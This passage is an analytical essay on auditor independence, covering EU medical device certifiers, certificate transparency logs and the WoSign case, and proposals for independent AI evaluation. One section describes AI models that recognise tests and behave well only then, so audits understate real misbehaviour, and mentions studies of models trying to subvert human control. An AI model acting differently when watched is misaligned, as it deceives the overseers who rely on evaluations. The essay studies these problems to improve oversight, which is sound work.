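A 2013 regulation required a joint inspection before a country could designate or redesignate a certifier, and one of the first five inspections led to the rejection of a new applicant. The Commission also recommended that certifiers make random surprise visits to factories and compare how much of a crucial raw material a company has bought with how many products it has made. That comparison might have exposed PIP. If a year's implants should contain ten tons of medical silicone and the company bought four, it must have filled some of them with something else.

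New EU rules, adopted in 2017, then made every certifier apply again. By October 2025, 51 had qualified to certify medical devices, and 12 more applications were pending. Qualifying took an average of 1,041 days, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). The most recent successful applicant took 745 days. The shortage of certifiers in the early years delayed new products, and legislators repeatedly gave companies more time to have their existing devices recertified.

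For some high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts now also gives an opinion on the certifier's assessment of the clinical evidence. The panel's work resembles a back-check, but the experts review the file instead of repeating the tests. They had issued 31 opinions by the time of the Commission's evaluation.

The evaluation found no major safety crisis since the new rules came in. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the Commission lacks good figures from before the change and many older devices haven't yet gone through the new process. National authorities still supervise certifiers without direct central oversight, and they interpret the rules differently. Fewer than 20% of respondents to a public consultation thought the rules did much for trust, although people with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

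In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the system. RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision* reports that, according to the certifiers' association, the changes would mean less sampling and fewer surprise audits. Certifiers have a financial reason to object, because they would lose paid work, but the old system lacked surprise audits when PIP was cheating.

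### How a break-in at one company endangered every website

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It looks for a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a given web address. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and traditionally any of them could issue one for any address. A bank that chose a good authority could still be impersonated if a careless one gave somebody else a certificate for the bank's address.

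On August 28, 2011, attackers used a false certificate for Google to intercept the traffic of several people in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose systems an intruder had broken into. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar, which later went bankrupt, had known about the break-in since at least July 19. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates but may never know the full number, because DigiNotar had no record of some of them.

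Authorities already had to pass outside audits. But according to the Certificate Transparency project's website, auditors tended to look more at an authority's procedures and past performance than at whether its certificates were technically correct. An authority with good procedures on the day of the audit could still issue a false certificate a month later. The owner of the web address might never find out, since only the victim's browser would receive the certificate.

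### How a public log exposes a false certificate

Google responded by launching public logs in March 2013, in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued.

An authority first makes a draft of the certificate, marked so that browsers won't accept it, and sends the draft to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. The authority attaches the timestamp to the final certificate. Chrome rejects certificates that haven't gone through this process, so an authority that keeps a certificate secret can't use it against Chrome users.

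The operator of a log might also delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, logs use hashes, which are short strings of characters that a formula computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a log stores four certificates, A, B, C and D, in a structure called a Merkle tree. Software computes a hash for each certificate. It then combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, does the same for C and D, and combines those two results into a final hash called the root. The root depends on all four certificates, so anyone who has saved it would notice if the operator later removed D or changed its date.

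The operator can also prove that A is in the log without sending the other certificates. It supplies the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. Anyone can compute the hash of A, combine it with those two, and check whether the result matches the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Authorities have logged more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, and a proof for one certificate in a log of that size would need about 32 hashes.

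As the log grows, a similar calculation shows that the new version contains everything in the old one. An operator could still show one version to the bank and another to the victim, but the two versions would have different roots, so anyone who compared the roots would discover the trick.

Chrome now rejects certificates that haven't been logged, so a dishonest authority that wants to impersonate a bank must log the false certificate. The bank can then see it in the log and recognize it as false, because the bank knows which certificates it ordered. It doesn't have to trust the authority or know anything about its procedures.

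A log doesn't show whether a certificate is genuine, so someone who can tell has to check the entries. A bank can pay for software that watches the logs for its name, but a small charity may not think of it. A log also doesn't prevent an attack, because the false certificate works until somebody notices it and browsers stop accepting it. The fixed period that the operator has to add new entries may give the attacker more time.

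### Two authorities caught backdating

Certificate authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash formula, by January 1, 2016. WoSign, a Chinese authority, kept issuing them and backdated them. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, without telling Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, even though Mozilla's rules required it to. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) says that both companies denied everything until Mozilla had enough data to prove it.

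Some of the evidence came from a log, where a StartCom certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, appeared in June 2016 (The Register, 2016). Mozilla believed StartCom had backdated it. One late entry doesn't prove this, since an authority could log an old certificate months after issuing it, but it gave investigators a lead. Backdating is harder now that a certificate has to come with a log's timestamp, which the authority can't choose.

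Mozilla stopped accepting certificates from either company dated after October 21, 2016. It warned that it would immediately and permanently stop trusting them if it found more backdating. Google (2016) took similar action in Chrome. For a time, it still accepted some older certificates, if the company had logged them or they belonged to known customers, so that websites could move to another authority. A year later, Mozilla (2017) announced that Firefox would remove both companies completely in January 2018.

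Mozilla also announced that it would no longer accept audits from WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Mozilla said the office had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". The ban did not cover the firm's other offices, but a certificate authority that wanted Firefox to accept its certificates no longer had a reason to hire the Hong Kong office.

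European governments took years to fix problems with their device certifiers, while browser makers acted against the certificate authority WoSign within a few months. Browser makers don't depend on fees from certificate authorities, and false certificates harm their own users. Browser makers can also withdraw trust through a software update, without approval from a court or government. This threatens an authority's business, because few websites would buy certificates that don't work in Chrome or Firefox.

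It is easier to be strict with small companies, but browser makers later also withdrew trust from Symantec, which had been one of the largest certificate authorities. The main objection to letting browser makers decide whom to trust is that it gives a few companies a lot of power. Google makes the most popular desktop browser, runs logs and owns websites that need certificates. An authority that Google treats unfairly has no comparable alternative. Public evidence makes such unfairness easier to spot but doesn't give the authority a right of appeal.

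### What each signal costs to fake

TRUSTe's seal was unreliable despite its high price, and an honest authority can log a certificate at almost no cost. The table runs from signals that require little more than a claim to signals that someone else can check.

| Signal | What it takes to fake | Was it faked? |
|---|---|---|
| A sober name and a claim of independence | A sentence | Yes, by GONGOs, zombie monitors and GFCN |
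| A published code of conduct | Copying a real one and leaving out the awkward parts | Yes, by GFCN |
| Signing the election observers' Declaration | A notice to the UN | Seldom, probably because few outsiders relied on it |
| A state registration number for AI auditors | A form | Not yet, because California's registry has until 2029 to open |
| A long, detailed report | About a dollar with a language model | Allegedly, in hundreds of Delve's SOC 2 reports |
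| A licensed accountant's signature | Under $2,000 for two audits, by one quote | The licenses were mostly real, but the testing allegedly wasn't |
| A website privacy seal | Up to $7,999 a year | Sites with TRUSTe's seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| UN consultative status | Paperwork and patience | Yes, at least 46 Chinese groups had leaders with state or party roles |
| Approval by a recognized accreditor | Finding a lax accreditor | Yes, ACICS approved a university with no sign of students |
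| A famous firm's name | Decades to build, but only a contract to borrow | Yes, in effect, on mortgage securities and at Brumadinho |
| Official certification of auditors | Qualified staff | Yes, Gujarat's certified auditors falsely passed 29% of readings |
| A European device certificate | Convincing documents and a clean factory on the day of the audit | Yes, by PIP |
| IFCN membership | $200, an outside assessor and a board vote | No documented case, but GFCN imitated the whole network |
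| An A from GANHRI | A suitable law and a peer review every five years | A captured institution could keep one for years |
| A record of unwelcome findings | Lost clients or lost access | No documented case, but an evaluator could fail a few small developers for show |
| Readings that match surprise back-checks | Usually, doing the measurements | Rarely, as false passes in Gujarat fell to about 5% |
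| A certificate in a public log | Publishing the forgery where its victim can see it | WoSign and StartCom backdated certificates and got caught |

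## Which of these safeguards could AI auditing use?

Gujarat's reform stopped factories from choosing their own auditors and had someone else repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Most proposals for AI auditing include only one of these safeguards.

### Taking the choice away from developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the auditors through fees. An auditor could then write a critical report without losing a client. Under such a system, Vale could not have dropped the firms that allegedly refused to certify the Brumadinho dam.

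But Gujarat's factories had to take part. In an opt-in system, a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, or leave after its first bad result. If nearly all its rivals had joined, customers might at least ask why it hadn't.

The clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and recommends that private auditors do the testing partly for that reason. Yet a federal body would still accredit the auditors. Assigning auditors by lot would stop officials from sending a hostile firm to a company they disliked, but they could still accredit only friendly firms.

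*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay assessors without government involvement. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, or $60 million to $300 million for six such companies. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million from donors in six months, so money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

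An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period. Under this plan, an assessor could safely displease one developer, but perhaps not all of them. If it found that the same attack defeated every developer's safeguards, all the contributors would have reason to want a different assessor or a smaller fund. A binding promise to pay for five years, whatever the findings, would reduce that risk.

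Koivula and Tlaie take TÜV, the German inspection system, as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures a boiler has to pay for damage caused by faults it misses. The modern TÜV companies in the Brumadinho and PIP cases had a different incentive because they took fees from the businesses they certified.

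Neither proposal would by itself expose an assigned auditor that tested nothing, though Koivula and Tlaie call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the work. A less drastic option is to let developers keep choosing their auditors and have a public board inspect the auditors' files, as the PCAOB does in finance. Commenters suggested such boards for AI to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy. Evidence from financial auditing suggests such inspections could help, even though the client would still pay the auditor.

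### Questions the developer hasn't seen

OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems and their solutions before it announced its score on them. Blind test data are meant to prevent this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started evaluating models on data that their developers haven't seen. The program is voluntary and has few datasets so far, and a good result isn't a government endorsement.

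A counterfeit evaluator couldn't invent a NIST score, because NIST could deny it. But if a model runs on its developer's computers, the blind test questions have to pass through those computers, and the developer could keep a copy. A developer allowed to enter many versions of a model can also pick the best score, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. NIST could deal with both problems by retiring questions after use and publishing every score.

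An accrediting body could also run blind tests on auditors. Suppose it plants five hidden flaws in a model and asks an evaluator to find them. If a careful evaluator has a 60% chance of finding each one, it has only a 1% chance of missing all five, whereas a counterfeit that never runs the model will miss them all. This would give quick evidence of competence in a field where real disasters are rare. A captured evaluator would do well if it knew it was being tested, so the body would have to disguise the test as an ordinary job, which would need a developer's cooperation.

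### A certificate from a company that sells insurance

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, announced a joint certification for AI systems, including agents, which act on a user's behalf. It combines a SOC 2 report with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk involved. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step and points to its quarterly retests. Her firm, Schellman, was the first that AIUC accredited to do these audits.

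According to Schellman, AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios, while a separate audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. If the audit firm signed without testing anything, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, AIUC's technical tests would therefore be unaffected.

But AIUC has a lot of power in this arrangement. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define what an agent is. A company could certify only its safest agent and let customers assume that the certificate covers the others.

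AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to certify honestly, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. The boiler association had the same incentive, and the argument has some force. But suppose AIUC earns $50,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent, and the policy pays at most $1 million. If a weak agent has a 3% chance of causing a full claim in a year, the expected loss is $30,000, and AIUC still expects to gain by certifying it. It would expect to lose money only if the chance were above 5%. AIUC could also charge more to insure a weak agent and give it the same certificate as a strong one. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to find out how risky an agent is, but a weaker reason to tell anyone else. AIUC has neither reason when the certified company doesn't buy a policy.

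AIUC's test for new auditors is better than some. An accreditor has to watch a firm carry out an audit before the firm gets full status, while new SOC 2 auditors can go 18 months without any review. But a firm can start advertising before anyone knows the result of that audit. Another audit firm, Sensiba, announced its provisional accreditation while its audit was still under way.

Certified companies will also be able to show an AIUC-1 "trustmark" on the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. A registry is harder to fake than a badge on a website, but a genuine seal can still be unreliable, as TRUSTe's was. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model version and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

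### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and Transluce's *Governance* page lists it among Transluce's work. An evaluator fills in the checklist for each evaluation, so readers can see who paid, who controlled the report and what ties the staff had. METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, have used it.

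Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist has serious gaps. One question on it is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer was no even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR reported the talks on its own disclosure page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed them.

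AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitor from controlling it. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no sign that the stake gives Anthropic any control.

Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling such evaluations clearly captured, because he documents ties but no altered findings. But the safeguards he suggests are sensible, and other fields already use them. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let experts with relevant company ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

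In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Accenture, as Anthropic's business partner, would probably fail that condition. The signatories also ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several of them run evaluator organizations and would benefit from such funding, but the request follows from the evidence about auditors who fear losing clients.

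SecureBio bars developers from redacting its results to conceal poor performance or unfavorable findings, a rule that would prevent one kind of capture. If SecureBio itself withholds dangerous details, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. An evaluator can adopt this rule on its own, provided developers still give it access.

Evaluators apply these rules to themselves, so AEF-1 is closer to the election observers' Declaration than to the IFCN's code, which relies on outside assessors. A counterfeit evaluator could fill in the checklist in an afternoon. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that professional bodies for AI auditors vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members when necessary. It also suggests that they consider membership terms that give overseers access to client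 information. Without such access, anyone investigating a suspicious audit might have only the published report.

### Saying how deep an audit went

An honest audit can still mislead a hospital that doesn't know how little the audit covered. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A customer that sees "AAL-1" would know that the audit didn't cover everything the developer does.

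Someone would also need to check how auditors assign the levels, since an auditor could give a superficial audit a high one. The levels measure how much assurance an audit offers, so a developer with a poor AAL-3 report might be more dangerous than one with a good AAL-1 report. Brundage and colleagues pair the levels with rules on independence, including standard contract terms against auditor shopping. They say even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, so higher levels may take years to reach.

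A level also doesn't show what the evaluator was looking for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state which risks a test addresses and what kind of user it represents. A test that imitates ordinary customers, for instance, is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

### What makes an AI model different from a chimney

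In Gujarat, back-checkers usually measured the same chimney about ten days after the auditor. But as Fathom points out, an AI system that passed last month may behave differently today. If a company updates its agent every three weeks, about four versions will come out between AIUC's quarterly tests. Developers could keep an exact copy of each audited version for back-checkers, and a certificate could lapse after a major update. Somebody would have to define "major", and developers would want a definition that covers few updates.

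Even a frozen copy of a model gives varying answers. Suppose an auditor attacks a model's safeguards 200 times and gets through 10 times, and a back-checker makes the same 200 attempts and gets through 18 times. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. If each made 2,000 attempts and got through 100 and 180 times, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Back-checks can therefore work on AI models, but they need many more repetitions than checking a chimney does, and a pay bonus based on small samples would mostly reward luck.

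Repeating a test doesn't help if the model can tell that it is a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behavior. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, two honest auditors would each measure a rate of about 0.5%. The back-check would confirm the first audit, but both would understate the real rate by a factor of ten.

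Other fields use surprise visits to counter rehearsed inspections, but a model may recognize a surprise test as easily as a scheduled one, so this may be the hardest problem to solve with their methods. Evaluators can instead study what models do in real work. A team of six from Apollo is spending four months inside OpenAI and will look at whether models try to subvert human control during training, during tests and while OpenAI's staff use them. The team will also check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

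This kind of work depends on access that the developer controls. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI then announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Safety researchers told reporters that the program falls far short of the promise (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he approves of all four evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start the program.

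Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI to review its internal tests for behavior such as deception. Even if a clearinghouse had assigned Transluce at random, OpenAI would still have decided which records Transluce could see. The rules would therefore have to set the terms of access as well as the choice of evaluator. Until they do, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a useful second-best. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn what it couldn't examine.

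Evaluators can't publish everything they find, either, because a public log of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would show attackers how to repeat them. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes the Canadian institute's answer as "selective disclosure", which means disclosing a test's purpose and method but not its questions or any dangerous details.

A public register could still use part of the idea behind certificate logs. Each entry could give the developer, the evaluator, the model version, the start date and the outcome, including "ended early". None of this would help an attacker. Auditor shopping would become visible, because a developer that dismissed two evaluators before passing with a third would have three entries. The evaluator could also publish a hash of its full test records on the day it signed. An investigator who later obtained the records could check whether anyone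 had rewritten them.

The register would be less powerful than a certificate log, though. An evaluator could spot a report that misused its name, as a bank can spot a false certificate, but outsiders couldn't tell from a register entry that an audit was careless.

Evaluators will also keep hiring from the companies they judge, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees may hold shares they can't sell for some time. The heart associations' rule could work here. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's systems work and suggest where to look, while colleagues without such ties wrote and signed the conclusion. In a team of ten with four people who recently left OpenAI, the other six could still sign. A small team of mostly OpenAI alumni would have to turn down the job.

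### Would strict rules shut out the critics?

Rules that keep out counterfeit evaluators can also keep out small, critical groups. If accreditation cost $400,000 in fees, paperwork and staff time, a nonprofit with an annual budget of $2 million would spend a fifth of it on accreditation, while a global consulting firm would spend a tiny share of its budget. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a track record in attacking AI systems, which is a reasonable test of skill, but no new group can pass it. Long waits for approval are another obstacle. Europe's most recently approved device certifier waited 745 days, and an AI evaluator's methods might be out of date after that long.

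The large firms that remained would also have the most other business to protect. And whoever grants accreditation can use that power against critics, as states on the UN's NGO committee have done by asking repeated questions.

Exempting small groups from the rules would be a mistake, since a counterfeit can easily be small. It would be safer to require accreditation only for audits that carry legal or commercial weight, and let anyone test released models and publish the results. Outsiders who do so may need legal protection from the developers they criticize, which a Princeton CITP workshop on independent evaluation discussed. An accreditor could also approve a group for one narrow task, such as testing for help with biological weapons, charge fees in proportion to income, and decide within a fixed time. The funding for new auditors in the clearinghouse proposal would also help.

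International recognition would save small evaluators from applying in every country. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a possible starting point because the network's members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. But if one approval were valid in every market, applicants would look for the most lenient authority, a known risk with Europe's device certificates.

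The cost of audits could also entrench large developers. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford audits and wants requirements to match the risk. Her firm sells audits, so she has a commercial interest in the rules, but her concern is still valid.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A developer that passes a narrow audit can show the result to customers and judges. People harmed by something the audit didn't cover might have been better off without it, because it didn't protect them and may make it harder for them to win a lawsuit.

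### Who could refuse a bad report?

The browser makers that refused WoSign's certificates took no fees from WoSign, had users at risk, and could act through a software update, but no one in AI has all three advantages.

The cloud companies that sell access to AI models come closest technically, because they could stop offering a model within hours. But Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Refusing to offer a model would cost them sales and reduce the value of their stakes in these developers.

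A developer's board can refuse a report before anyone outside sees it. Stan reports that under the White House accord, companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due the same day, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. The auditor may therefore start before it has standards to check against, and the company will write those standards. Directors can demand better work, and the AI Evaluator Forum calls in its letter for evaluators to be able to reach them directly. But directors also answer to shareholders who may prefer an early release.

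Insurers have a better incentive, since they pay when an audit misses something. They could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if it relies on an auditor they don't trust. This should work for ordinary harms, such as an agent that deletes a client's files, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be global and systemic, which makes them hard to insure. A developer that expects never to pay for a disaster also has little reason to insure against one, and Koivula and Tlaie argue that strong liability laws would be needed too.

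If a government doesn't accept an audit report, its regulator could order another audit, if the law allowed that, or the government could decline to buy the model. Declining to buy needs no new power over private customers, and it would matter to developers that want public contracts. But officials may be reluctant to reject a domestic company's model, or too eager to reject one from a company they dislike.

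Large private buyers, such as hospitals or banks, could publish a shared list of AI auditors whose reports they accept, and exclude others as Mozilla excluded WoSign's auditor. A hospital that rejects a report on its own loses a supplier, but if 50 hospitals reject it, the developer might hire a different auditor. The buyers would need evidence to exclude an auditor, such as failed back-checks or a record of audits that ended early, and almost nobody collects it now.
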